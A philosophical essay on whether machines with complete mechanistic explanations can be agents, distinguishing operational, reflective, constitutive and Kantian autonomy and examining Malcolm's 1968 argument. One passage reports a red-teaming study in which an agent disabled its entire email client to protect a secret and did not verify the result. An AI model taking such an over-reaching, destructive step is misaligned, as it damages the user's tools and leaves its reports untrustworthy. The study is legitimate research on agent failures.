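# Whether a machine that can be explained mechanically can still be an autonomous agent

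## What it means to explain a machine by its mechanism

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a machine can be an agent if its parts and their interactions explain everything it does. Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, rather than merely being moved. Autonomy means self-government, though writers use the word in several senses. The disagreement also applies to humans, since a human brain also has interacting parts.

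Suppose a bank's program rejects a loan application, and engineers read its complete log to find out why. They find that the program multiplied the applicant's income, debts and years at the same address by fixed weights, added up the results, compared the sum with a threshold and printed a refusal. Some people would say that the program obviously decided to refuse the loan, because it took in the facts and gave a verdict that other facts would have changed. Others would say that a sum fell below a threshold, and that if anyone decided anything, it was the people who chose the weights. Both sides accept every line of the log, so examining the program further in the same way will not settle their disagreement.

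### Parts, activities and organisation

The engineers' account is a simple mechanistic explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) defines a mechanism as a set of parts that produce or underlie some phenomenon through their activities and organisation, a minimal definition that philosophers of science have broadly adopted. The phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. For example, the paint on a steam engine is part of the engine but not part of the mechanism that makes it run. Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a mere collection of parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a pile of sand, whose mass is the sum of its grains' masses however they are arranged, with a mantle clock, which keeps time only if each part is in its place.

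Many true and useful statements don't meet this standard. A falling barometer lets a sailor predict a storm but doesn't explain it. Saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic power only restates the effect. An explanation can also be etiological, describing how the loan program came to have its weights, or constitutive, describing how those weights turn an application into a refusal. The argument about agency mostly concerns constitutive explanation, although a machine's history matters to anyone who thinks that a designed thing cannot govern itself.

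### The Watt governor

James Watt's centrifugal governor, which holds a steam engine at a steady speed, is a standard example in this literature. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, explains it part by part. Two hinged arms hang from a spindle on the engine's flywheel. When the flywheel speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise. A linkage connects them to the steam valve, so as they rise the valve begins to close, less steam reaches the engine and the flywheel slows. When the flywheel turns too slowly, the arms drop, the valve opens and the engine speeds up again.

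The physics of the arms fits on one line. Let θ be their angle from the vertical, ω the speed of the engine, n a gearing constant, g the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges, and let a prime mark a rate of change:

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r θ′

The first term is the outward effect of the rotation, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction, which stops the arms from swinging back and forth forever. Once the arms have settled, θ′ and θ″ are both zero. If the engine turns fast enough to lift the arms, the equation then reduces to cos θ = g/(l n² ω²). A higher speed makes the right-hand side smaller, so the angle is larger. Each steady speed therefore has its own arm height, which the linkage relies on.

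Bechtel was answering the philosopher Timothy van Gelder, who in 1995 had contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary one run by a computer program. The program would carry out separate operations, each of which could be assigned to a little agent with a single job. Van Gelder thought the Watt governor could not be divided up that way. Bechtel replied that the flywheel, arms and valve plainly do different jobs, even if they are not the jobs a programmer would have listed in advance. He also noticed that describing the parts takes a different vocabulary from describing the whole governor. The arms move in and out under centrifugal force, and one can describe that movement without mentioning regulation. To explain how the governor regulates the engine, one must also see that the angle of the arms carries information about speed in a form that the linkage can pass on to the valve.

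So the governor has about as complete a mechanistic explanation as anything does, and that explanation includes no goal. The governor still controls the engine, and Wheeler's *Autonomy* uses it to illustrate that governance, for machines, means control. Hardly anyone would call the governor an agent, but the example doesn't establish why. The complete explanation may rule out agency, or the device may just be too simple, with one quantity to respond to and one way to respond. People who agree that the governor isn't an agent can therefore still disagree about anything more complicated.

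### When every operation is known and few are understood

A trained neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure has adjusted, example by example, to improve its outputs. Each operation is simple arithmetic, and engineers can record every one. But the record would explain little, because it does not show which operations work together as parts or what those parts do.

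Interpretability research studies what the internal states of a trained network represent and do, and tries to supply this kind of explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that the field ultimately seeks mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes the same aim in its definition, which requires explanations to concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace causes and be open to refutation.

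Researchers disagree about how far the field has got. In late 2025 Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the AI company's page for this research, stated of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". One reason for this pessimism was that single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In one image model, for example, researchers found a neuron, now famous, that became active for pictures of cats' faces and also for pictures of car fronts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence and can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one early image model had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.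 Cammarata offers the general claim as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, researchers can understand the parts of these models but would still need to work out how those parts are organised.

Two leading teams have stopped making a complete mechanistic explanation their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards near-term safety work and towards describing what models do at different levels of abstraction. Neither change shows that a complete explanation is impossible, but nobody has one for a large language model today, so anyone who argues from one can only argue hypothetically.

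Even before these models existed, people could have every step of a program and still not understand it. *Autonomy and Artificiality* (Boden, 1993) describes a graphics program by Karl Sims that evolved images by making random changes to the small pieces of code that generated them. Sims could read the code behind any image, but he often could not tell why it produced that image, partly because the program made several changes at once.

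### Goals, reasons and levels of description

People usually explain one another's behaviour differently. Anna left the party early because she wanted to catch the last train and believed that it went at eleven. This is an intentional explanation, which accounts for behaviour by beliefs, desires, goals or intentions. It makes her leaving intelligible by showing that it was sensible, given what she wanted and believed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that some philosophers think such explanations place a person's states in a rational order as well as a causal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes a mechanism that carries out an inference from the logical relation between premise and conclusion that makes it an inference. Many philosophers of mechanism still hope to fit intentional explanation into a broadly causal picture, but whether they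 can is unsettled.

The same mechanism can be described at different levels of detail. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three: the function the mechanism computes, the algorithm it uses to compute it, and the hardware that carries out the algorithm. The loan program estimates who will repay, it does so by weighing and adding, and transistors switch on and off as it runs. These descriptions are uncontroversial, but people disagree about whether the program can also be described as trying to avoid bad loans.

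Philosophers of mechanism also use "level" more narrowly, for the relation between a whole and its working parts. In this sense, the valve is at a lower level than the governor because it is one of the parts that make the governor work. Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024), in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, warn of "considerable danger of equivocation" between this use and others. That danger arises here because the program's goal, if it has one, is not a larger object with the algorithm as a part. Descriptions of the goal and the algorithm would be two accounts of one system, and showing that one rules out the other takes a separate argument.

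### What a mechanism does not imply

Much of the unease about mechanism is about ideas often associated with it, such as determinism, the thesis that the state of things at one time fixes everything that happens later. A mechanism can involve chance, because its parts act randomly or because their arrangement is unstable. In a language model, for example, the network produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it commonly draws one at random, so a full account of the mechanism includes the draw. But this gives little support to the hope that chance makes room for agency. If the linkage of a Watt governor moved partly at random, the device would be a worse governor and no more of an agent.

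A process can be mechanical without being predictable. Boden thought that many people feel AI as a threat to their self-esteem because they assume that whatever works by mechanism must be predictable, and she pointed to chaos theory in reply. Some processes follow fixed rules exactly, but their equations have no solution that would let anyone calculate a later state directly, so one has to run the process to find out what happens. Boden suggested that the same is true of many human choices, and that a person may learn the outcome of even their own choices only by making them. Unpredictability is not a reason to call something an agent, however, since the weather is hard to predict too.

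The belief that only the lowest level is real is the most firmly held of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the link between mechanism and reductionism "probably the most commonly misplaced intuition about the concept". In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe a cascade of explanations, each suited to its own level, in which lower-level explanations do not replace higher-level ones. A biologist can explain how the heart pumps by describing its chambers and valves, and then explain how a chamber contracts, but still needs the first explanation to account for the pumping. In *Reducing psychology while maintaining its autonomy via mechanistic explanations* (2007), Bechtel adds that scientists have to discover how parts are organised and cannot simply derive it from knowledge of the parts.

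Boden's example is a computer simulation of flocking. Each simulated bird follows three rules: keep a minimum distance from other objects, match the speed of its neighbours, and move towards the middle of them. The resulting flock can part around an obstacle and rejoin on the far side. The three rules completely explain how the flock parts, even though none of them refers to a flock. Parting is still a behaviour of the flock rather than of any single bird.

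Molina Marchese (2026) argues in *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations* that mechanistic explanations work only by identifying types of higher-level phenomena with types of mechanism, and that for the mind this means reduction to brain states. Mechanists may be committed to this reduction, but it would not make minds unreal, just as identifying water with H₂O did not make water unreal. Someone who accepts that a decision is a brain state needs a further premise to conclude that there are no decisions.

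Some critics complain that the minimal definition of a mechanism is nearly trivial. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, reports the worry that on a loose enough definition everything is a mechanism. On the minimal definition, a human brain works by a mechanism just as the loan program does, so having a mechanism cannot separate people from machines. Hochstein also insists on the difference between a mechanism in the world and somebody's account of it. In the claim worth arguing about, "a complete explanation exists" must mean that there is a complete mechanism to describe, whether or not anyone has described it. If it meant that someone had written the explanation down, the loan program might have been an agent until the engineers finished reading the log, which is hard to believe.

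The dispute is over whether a complete mechanistic explanation of a system rules out its being an agent. Those who hold that mechanism excludes purpose, as Norman Malcolm argued in 1968, say it does, and conclude that purposes can explain behaviour only where a complete mechanistic explanation is lacking. Eliminativists agree that it does, but they take the mechanistic explanation to be complete and conclude that we should stop talking of agents, either for every system or for AI alone. Compatibilists say it does not, because they take agency to be a fact about a system at a higher level of description, the level we use when we take Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" and treat the system as having beliefs and goals. Those who would build autonomy from control structures also say it does not, and conclude that some mechanisms govern themselves, depending on how they direct, monitor and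 change their own behaviour. Those who hold that only self-producing systems act for themselves can take the same side, since a living cell may have a mechanism and still be an agent, yet deny that the loan program is an agent because it does nothing to produce or maintain itself.

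## Why agency and autonomy are different things

Agency and autonomy are different properties, so someone could accept that the bank's loan program acts and still deny that it governs itself. The distinction applies to people too. A soldier digging a trench on his sergeant's orders is an agent, because he is pursuing a goal, adjusting his digging to the soil and stopping when the trench is deep enough. But the goal came from the sergeant, who can change it at any moment.

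Many writers explain agency in terms of autonomy. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, first describe agency broadly as being "able to act autonomously". For their own purposes, they then treat it as goal-directedness, which means acting as if trying to push the world in a particular direction. A system could do that under constant supervision. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, quotes another definition of digital agency, as the capability of machines to "act autonomously, but on behalf of humans". Product names add to the confusion, since companies sell both "autonomous agents" and "conversational agents". Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a tension between this vocabulary and the philosophical one, because AI researchers often call a system an agent without supposing that it has subjectivity or moral responsibility.

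Agency and autonomy can be distinguished. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) connects agency with acting intentionally and autonomy with running after deployment with little or no human intervention. But "autonomy" has at least three other meanings, and much of the confusion comes from switching between them.

### Four senses of autonomy

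A system has operational autonomy when it works for some time without human intervention. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, illustrate this with two cars. A self-driving car can find its own way along different routes, while a remote-controlled car needs constant human input to move. Operational autonomy is always limited to some task and some stretch of time. The self-driving car needs no help with the route, but a passenger tells it where to go and it will eventually need maintenance. Engineers usually mean this kind of autonomy, which is close to the "milder sense" in which Wheeler calls cars and weapons autonomous once people cede control to them.

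Reflective autonomy is the capacity to assess and revise one's own goals and the processes that direct one's behaviour. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained self-government in terms of second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. In Frankfurt's view, she governs herself when she acts on the desire she wants to act on. Critics reply that an oppressive upbringing could have given her the second-order desire as well. Many philosophers therefore add that her values must be authentically her own, and some add that she must have worthwhile options. Formosa and colleagues borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, who can choose to drink his drop of water now or later but is hardly directing his life.

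Autonomy does not require doing everything oneself. In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI*, Prunkl imagines that Sarah asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and lets him choose what to buy. Sarah keeps her autonomy because she handed over the decision voluntarily. Prunkl observes that hardly any human would be autonomous if autonomy meant independence.

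Constitutive autonomy is a system's production and maintenance of itself. *I Act Therefore I Live* (Tomczyk, 2024) traces the idea to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described a living thing as a network of processes that produce components, which in turn sustain the network and separate it from its surroundings. The usual example is a bacterium swimming towards a higher concentration of glucose. It keeps itself alive, but it has no reflective autonomy because it can't consider whether staying alive is worth the effort.

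Immanuel Kant's sense of autonomy is stricter than any of these. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he held that a will is autonomous when it gives itself the law, by acting on a principle because every rational being could will that principle as a law. He thought that a will that takes its principle from a desire still takes it from outside. His shopkeeper, who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business, does the right thing, but his principle depends on his wish for profit. Even if the shopkeeper has examined that wish and approved of it, and so has reflective autonomy, he has not acted autonomously in Kant's sense.

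### Two arguments that change the subject

A machine can work unsupervised without having a will of its own, though people often infer the second from the first. This inference confuses operational autonomy with reflective or moral autonomy. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, finds a risk of this confusion in the literature on military robots, where Robert Sparrow wrote in 2007 that "autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand". Tollon imagines a drone that, after take-off, flies itself to a location that a person programmed beforehand. The strike kills civilians because the person chose the wrong place. The drone was autonomous throughout the flight, yet nobody would hold it responsible. The example doesn't refute Sparrow if he meant a stronger kind of autonomy, and Tollon notes that he stays agnostic about whether machines could be fully autonomous. The mistake is to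 apply Sparrow's sentence to a drone that has only operational autonomy.

The opposite argument is that a machine does not act because it has no will of its own. Formosa and colleagues come close to this view. They define basic agency as goal-directed action that responds to the environment, and they attribute it to bacteria but not to present AI systems, largely because people specified those systems' objectives in advance. But bacteria did not choose their goal of survival either. If a goal that comes from elsewhere is enough to rule out agency, then bacteria should not count as agents.

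Formosa and colleagues could answer that the bacterium's goal serves the bacterium, while the machine's goal serves its designer. This is a serious reply, but it appeals to constitutive autonomy and needs a separate argument that only self-maintaining things can have goals. They also say that systems such as ChatGPT cannot adapt to new contexts, an empirical claim that now looks outdated. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, describes agents that adapt their reasoning while carrying out a task.

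Animals pose a further difficulty for anyone who makes agency depend on reflection. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, says that dogs and people both perform acts, though only people can deliberate on reasons. A tree does not act when it grows leaves. A dog that digs up a bone does act, and is therefore an agent without reflective autonomy.

### Five cases

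The table applies these distinctions. A system counts as an agent if it pursues a goal and adjusts what it does to circumstances, regardless of where the goal came from.

| Case | Agency | Operational autonomy | Reflective autonomy | Constitutive autonomy | Autonomy in Kant's sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A timer that runs for years | No | Yes, for years | No | No | No |
| A game-playing program | Yes, but minimal | Yes, within the game | No | No | No |
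| A person obeying orders | Yes | Little, under close supervision | Has the capacity but may not use it | Yes, as a living body | Not if fear or habit is the motive |
| A language-model agent on a day-long task | Yes, though some philosophers dispute it | Yes, for the day | Revises its plans, but little sign that it assesses its main goal | No | No |
| A reflective adult | Yes | Usually, with much help from others | Yes | Yes, as a living body | When acting on principle for its own sake |

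Of the five, the timer runs the longest without supervision and is the hardest to call an agent. If it is set to switch on the lamps in a greenhouse at six every morning, it will keep switching at six after someone has removed the lamps. The person obeying orders has plenty of agency but hardly any operational autonomy. Using one word for both properties would mean ranking the timer and the person on a single scale, and there is no sensible way to do that.

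The language-model agent is the hardest to classify. If a programmer asks it to find and repair a fault in a large piece of software and comes back the next day, it might have formed a theory of the fault, tested it, given it up and tried another. The timer and a simple game-player can't revise sub-goals like this, but it was still the programmer who decided that the fault was worth repairing.

### Three roles for artificial agents

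Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman proposed in 2014 three things people might mean when they call an artefact an agent. Tollon describes all three to criticise the third.

In one sense, an artefact can be an agent by making a causal difference in combination with people, as does the system that keeps an orbiting spacecraft pointing the right way. Johnson distinguishes this system from a hammer because its designers built the task into it, whereas a hammer contains no specification of what to hit.

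An artefact can also act for someone. A trading program, for example, can now buy shares for a client, as a stockbroker once did by telephone. The client sets some limits, and the program works out the individual trades. Johnson and Noorman compare such a program to a lawyer representing a client, but only as an analogy. They point out that a traffic light and an officer directing traffic perform the same function, yet we judge the two differently in moral terms. This second role fits the distinction between agency and autonomy well, because a surrogate's purpose is to pursue somebody else's goal.

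The remaining role they discuss is autonomous agency, and they separate two senses of "autonomous". In the engineering sense, an autonomous system operates independently of human control. In the moral sense, it can freely choose how it acts. They think that only human beings are autonomous in the moral sense, and that this is why it makes sense to give people rules and blame those who break them. Engineers can still call machines autonomous if they make clear which sense they mean.

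Tollon accepts the first two roles and would drop the third. His objection to the engineering sense comes from the computer scientist Richard Alterman. When a running system meets an error, its developers take it back, repair it and start it again, and this happens many times. The system's intelligence is a product of both the developers' preparation and its running, so Tollon concludes that "independence from human control" does not describe how anyone develops AI.

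Tollon's other objection is that Johnson's moral sense of autonomy depends on a disputed theory of free will. Johnson holds that people are free and responsible because their decisions are not determined. Many philosophers reject that view, so one would have to settle the free will debate before saying whether anything is autonomous. Tollon recommends less ambitious definitions of autonomy, such as the ability to act according to one's aims or free from manipulation.

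The objection about free will seems right, but it doesn't apply to reflective autonomy as defined above, since a person can reconsider her goals whether or not that process is deterministic. The objection about development proves less than Tollon wants. A system can run on its own between rounds of human work on it, just as a ship can cross the ocean without a tug and then return to port for repairs. But Alterman's cycle does show that a claim of operational autonomy means little unless it includes how long the system ran, at what task, and how often people had to step in.

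### Accounts that put autonomy inside agency

Some philosophers treat autonomy as part of agency. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) require an agent to be able to change state in response to a stimulus (interactivity), change state without a stimulus (autonomy), and change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). They conclude that something can be a moral agent, performing good or evil actions, without free will, mental states or responsibility.

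This account uses "autonomy" in a sense so weak that the word hardly fits. A greenhouse timer counts as autonomous because it changes state each morning without anyone touching it. The timer is still correctly ruled out as an agent, but only because it fails the other two criteria. A reader who took "autonomous" in Kant's sense would badly misunderstand the theory.

Floridi and Sanders also hold that whether something meets the criteria depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer has chosen to describe. Suppose a scheduling program prompts a language model every half hour. If an observer describes only the model, each prompt is an outside stimulus and the model never starts anything. If the observer describes the model and the scheduler as a single system, it changes state by itself. Neither description is wrong, so this sort of autonomy is a poor basis for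 deciding whether the system has a will.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives up the search for a single criterion and describes an agency profile with five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness:** seeking certain states in many kinds of situation and maintaining them against disturbance.
- **Autonomy:** functioning without someone else's intentional intervention, and at higher levels relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
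- **Efficacy:** affecting the world without anyone's mediation.
- **Planning:** making decisions that depend on one another over time, with a learned sense of what is useful for later.
- **Intentionality:** acting for reasons, which may require representing them as reasons and being able to endorse or reject them.

Dung says that one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension of agency and higher on at least one. So if one system scores higher on planning and the other on efficacy, neither has more agency overall.

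Dung does not treat all the dimensions equally, because nothing counts as an agent without goal-directedness. Dung imagines a robot that selects its movements at random. It needs no one to start it or help it, so strictly speaking it behaves autonomously and efficaciously, but Dung concludes that it is not an agent because it pursues no goal. Dung also argues that something can have a degree of agency with no autonomy, and uses ChatGPT as an example. It does nothing until someone sends it a prompt, so it lacks even minimal autonomy, but Dung thinks that sufficiently complex language models are best predicted by attributing to them the goal of predicting text accurately.

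Dung's profile lists what other philosophers call autonomy under intentionality. Endorsing or rejecting one's reasons is part of reflective autonomy, and Dung uses the intentionality heading for representing reasons as reasons, an idea taken from Christine Korsgaard, who works in Kant's tradition. The dimension labelled "autonomy" is mostly operational, but a highly autonomous system must also be able to develop goals that its designer did not intentionally give it. Cats qualify because they acquire new preferences during their lives.

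Chai and Railton have a similar scheme with seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They define autonomy as the ability to exercise the other six more or less without external control, so a system with none of those six cannot be autonomous. A motion-sensitive light switch has very little agency by their standard. The larva of a sponge, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, has a low but real degree of agency, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts itself when the floor is dusty. A speck of dust might follow the same path across the room as the vacuum cleaner, but the draught would control its movement.

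Chai and Railton discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It shows how independent a system can be without governing itself. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human input, and it discovered moves that no one had taught it, but its goal was still to win at chess. Chai and Railton say that in most current AI agents, too, people specify the end and the system is free to form sub-goals and plans. They add that agency in general doesn't require this arrangement, since humans and other animals modify their ends as well.

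### What scales of autonomy measure

Engineers often grade autonomy by levels. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes six for artificial agents. An L0 system has no autonomy and in effect runs a hard-coded task. An L1 system supports a human, and an L2 system carries out well-defined sub-tasks by itself. An L3 system has full autonomy in some conditions but may ask the human to take over. An L4 system has continuous full autonomy, which a human can override, and an L5 system has full autonomy in all conditions. The paper's subtitle refers to rethinking the "agency" of artificial teammates, but the scale grades "autonomy".

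These levels mostly describe the relation between a system and its supervisors. If the operator of an L4 delivery robot loses the only device that can override it, the robot moves towards L5, even though nothing inside it has changed and it still delivers the same parcels to the same addresses. A thoughtful adult in a closely supervised job would rank near the bottom of the scale.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, used the scale to rate real systems. They gave six language-model agents their own virtual machines, email accounts, file storage and access to a group chat, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The agents sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. One had no tool for deleting a message, so it disabled its entire email client to protect a secret,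 and it did not properly check that the secret was gone. Shapira and colleagues rated the agents L2.

The step from L2 to L3 complicates the claim that the scale measures only independence. On their reading, an L3 agent must monitor its own limits and hand over control before it gets into trouble. That is a modest form of self-direction, and it makes the agent more ready to accept human control. But the agent only monitors whether it can do the task. Reflective autonomy would require it to consider whether the task is worth doing, and no level on the scale includes that requirement, not even L5.

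The same experiment shows the difference between having the means of self-government and using them. By default, the software woke each agent every thirty minutes with a checklist. The agents could edit the checklist and their own operating instructions, so an agent could have given itself a long project and worked through it. They almost never did this, and instead asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told one of them to act autonomously. The scheduling software was faulty for part of the study, which may explain some of this, but after fixing it Shapira and colleagues still did not see agents take on such projects without explicit instructions. They tested models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Even an agent that rewrote its instructions every day would have reflective autonomy only if it did so because it had assessed them.

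### Whether an agent needs some self-direction

There is a good case that agency requires at least some autonomy. When a gardener waters roses with a hose, the gardener is the agent and the hose only delivers the water. A machine that merely passes on what its designers and users put into it looks more like the hose, and calling it an agent with no autonomy would be a contradiction. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier therefore wants AI researchers to use "agent" more narrowly, for systems that things can be "up to" and that can act autonomously.

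The philosophy of action starts from a similar thought. Wong contrasts a person who raises a hand in greeting with one whose hand rises because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain. In the second case the movement happens to the person. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, whose theory Tomczyk reports, turn this into a requirement for agency. An agent must be a distinct individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms. An inner source is not enough, since the tremors of Parkinson's disease come from within the person but are not actions. Tomczyk also complains that AI researchers who define agents by their independence seldom say what that independence consists of.

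The objection is right that an agent's own states must contribute something to what it does, in light of the situation and the goal. But the soldier in the trench easily meets this requirement. The sergeant's order affects the digging only because the soldier understands it, and he could misunderstand it, refuse it or find a better place to dig. He has this much self-direction even though he is closely supervised and has not reflected on the war. So agency requires some self-direction, but much less than reflective autonomy does. Reflective autonomy also requires agency, because a system must have goals before it can revise them.

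Barandiaran and his colleagues would not accept that so little is enough for agency, because they think the norms must come from the system's own organisation. Tomczyk points out that designers set even the boundaries of an artificial system. This is a substantive claim about what makes a goal a system's own, and it goes beyond defining "agent". If it is true, the game-playing program and the language-model agent are not agents, and only the two humans should keep their "yes" in the table's agency column.

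## The argument that a complete mechanism leaves no room for purposes

The soldier in the trench counted as an agent because his understanding of the order affected how he dug. But if a complete account of his nerves and muscles explained every stroke of the spade, his understanding and aims might seem to explain nothing further. Norman Malcolm, a philosopher at Cornell, developed this idea into a detailed argument in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968).

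Malcolm used "mechanism" for the thesis that a theory of the nervous system could explain and predict every bodily movement of humans and other animals, except those produced by an outside force, such as someone pushing your arm up. Nobody had such a theory in 1968 or has one now. Malcolm asked what would follow if there were one and it were true.

### The man, the hat and the ladder

The wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder. We would normally explain this by saying that he wanted his hat back and believed he had to climb the ladder to reach it. Malcolm calls intentional explanations like this one "purposive".

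The neurological theory would explain the climb with laws of the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m". Given the law and the fact that the man was in state q, a scientist could deduce that his foot would rise to the next rung. The neural state is sufficient for the movement, so the scientist doesn't need to know what the man wanted, and the theory has no terms for wants, beliefs or intentions.

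Malcolm argues that the two explanations conflict. If the man's neural states were enough to make him climb the ladder, he would have climbed it in exactly the same way without wanting his hat. His desire therefore had nothing to do with his climbing, and the intentional explanation is false. Since the theory covers every human movement, the same is true of everything anyone does. Malcolm concludes that if mechanism is true, nobody has any intentions, desires or beliefs. He reaches this drastic conclusion because he thinks wanting and doing are connected by meaning.

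### A principle that no experiment could refute

The intentional explanation relies on a general principle that if a man wants his hat and believes he must climb a ladder to get it, he will climb the ladder, provided that nothing stands in the way. The obstacle might be a missing ladder, a fear of heights, or a suspicion that someone will take the ladder away while he is on the roof. Malcolm says that if there is no obstacle, real or imagined, and the man still stays on the ground, he can't really have wanted his hat back. The principle is true because of what "want" means, so no experiment could refute it.

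The principle can be hard to apply. Malcolm imagines a lazy youth who says he wants to be a trapeze artist and believes this requires daily exercise, but often skips it. His laziness may be interfering with a real ambition, or he may not really want to be a trapeze artist. Malcolm thinks some cases like this have no definite right answer.

Neural laws, by contrast, are what philosophers call contingent, meaning that they could have been false even if they are true. Suppose that a certain neural state always makes people raise their right hand, unless the arm is broken or something holds it down. This could have been false, because raising a hand isn't part of what it means to be in that neural state.

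Malcolm infers that neural laws could not be more basic than the principle about wanting. He explains "more basic" with an example about hunger. Suppose that going without food for a certain time always makes people hungry, but only by producing a certain chemical condition in the body's tissues. The law about fasting then depends on the law about tissues, and it would fail if fasting stopped producing that condition. A principle that is true by meaning can't fail, so it can't depend on a law of nature in this way.

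Other philosophers went further and concluded from the same connection in meaning between wanting and doing that wants are not causes at all. *Functional Explanations* (2014) traces their reasoning to David Hume's view that causes and effects are only contingently connected. Malcolm doesn't argue this way because he thinks it imposes a rule on the word "cause" that ordinary speakers don't follow. If someone asks what caused you to climb the ladder, "I wanted to get my hat" is a perfectly good answer.

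Malcolm is right that neurology could not refute the principle, but this protects intentional explanation less than it seems to. A fragile glass breaks when something hits it hard enough, unless something interferes. No chemist could refute that, because it is true by the meaning of "fragile". But a chemist can explain why a particular glass is fragile, and it would not have been fragile if its bonds had been stronger. Similarly, the principle about wanting may not depend on neurology, but the fact that this man wants his hat depends entirely on his brain. Wright (1974), in *Mechanisms and Purposive Behavior III*, rejected four arguments that purposiveness, understood as a disposition like fragility, conflicts with neurophysiology.

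Some behaviourists went beyond comparing wanting with fragility and defined an intention as nothing more than a pattern of behaviour. Malcolm objects that nobody could complete the list of things that might interfere with an intention, and that some items on it would themselves be desires or beliefs. For example, a man about to climb the ladder may stop because he thinks he will look ridiculous. This is a good objection to the definition, but one can accept the comparison without accepting the definition.

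*Malcolm's Argument*, a course page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, sets out the reasoning in numbered premises. In this version, Malcolm moves directly from the claim that neural laws can't be more basic to the claim that the two explanations can't both be true of the same behaviour. A glass can break both because it was fragile and because its bonds were weak, so this inference is a bad one. But Malcolm also has a separate argument that the two explanations conflict.

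### Whether he would have climbed anyway

Malcolm argues separately that if the man's neural state was sufficient to make him climb, his desire was not a cause. If the desire had been a cause, he would not have climbed without it. But with a sufficient neural state, he would have climbed with or without the desire.

In a 1969 reply, Alvin Goldman agreed that a desire causes an action only if the action would not have happened without it, leaving aside cases in which two separate causes are each enough. But he denied that a sufficient neural cause makes the desire unnecessary. A neural state is sufficient if the movement follows whenever the state occurs. This leaves open what would have happened if the man had not wanted his hat, because his brain might then have been in a different state. Goldman suggested that laws of nature could link people's wants with their neural states. If they do,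 then without the desire the man would not have been in that neural state, and so he would not have climbed.

A car pulls to the left because the pressure in one of its tyres is low. A complete account of the air molecules, the rubber and the road would explain this without using the word "pressure". But the car still would not have pulled to the left at normal pressure, since the molecules would then have been different. Malcolm's inference works only if we can take away the man's desire and leave his brain exactly as it was, and mechanism gives us no reason to think we can.

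The argument fails at this step. Mechanism guarantees that the man would still climb without his desire only if his brain stays the same, and it may be impossible to remove the desire without changing his brain.

Malcolm anticipates a similar reply from philosophers who hold that an intention is identical to a neural condition. He answers that it is meaningless to look for an intention at some place in the brain. One could stipulate that the intention is wherever the matching neural process is, but then the identity would be stipulated, not discovered. His opponents could instead say that having the intention is the same as being in the neural condition, but he thinks they could not explain how these are one property rather than two that always occur together.

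The point about location is weak, because a car's speed is a physical fact about the car even though it makes no sense to ask where in the car the speed is. The other point is harder to answer, and anyone who holds that an intention is identical to a neural condition has to answer it. Goldman doesn't have to, because he can block Malcolm's step without that claim. If the desire and the neural state always occur together as a matter of law, removing one removes the other.

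Douglas Long, in *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds*, also thinks Malcolm demands more of his opponents than their argument needs. For Long, it is enough that this man's wanting his hat, on this occasion, corresponded to some complicated arrangement in his body without which his legs would not have moved as they did, even if no law covers everyone who wants a hat.

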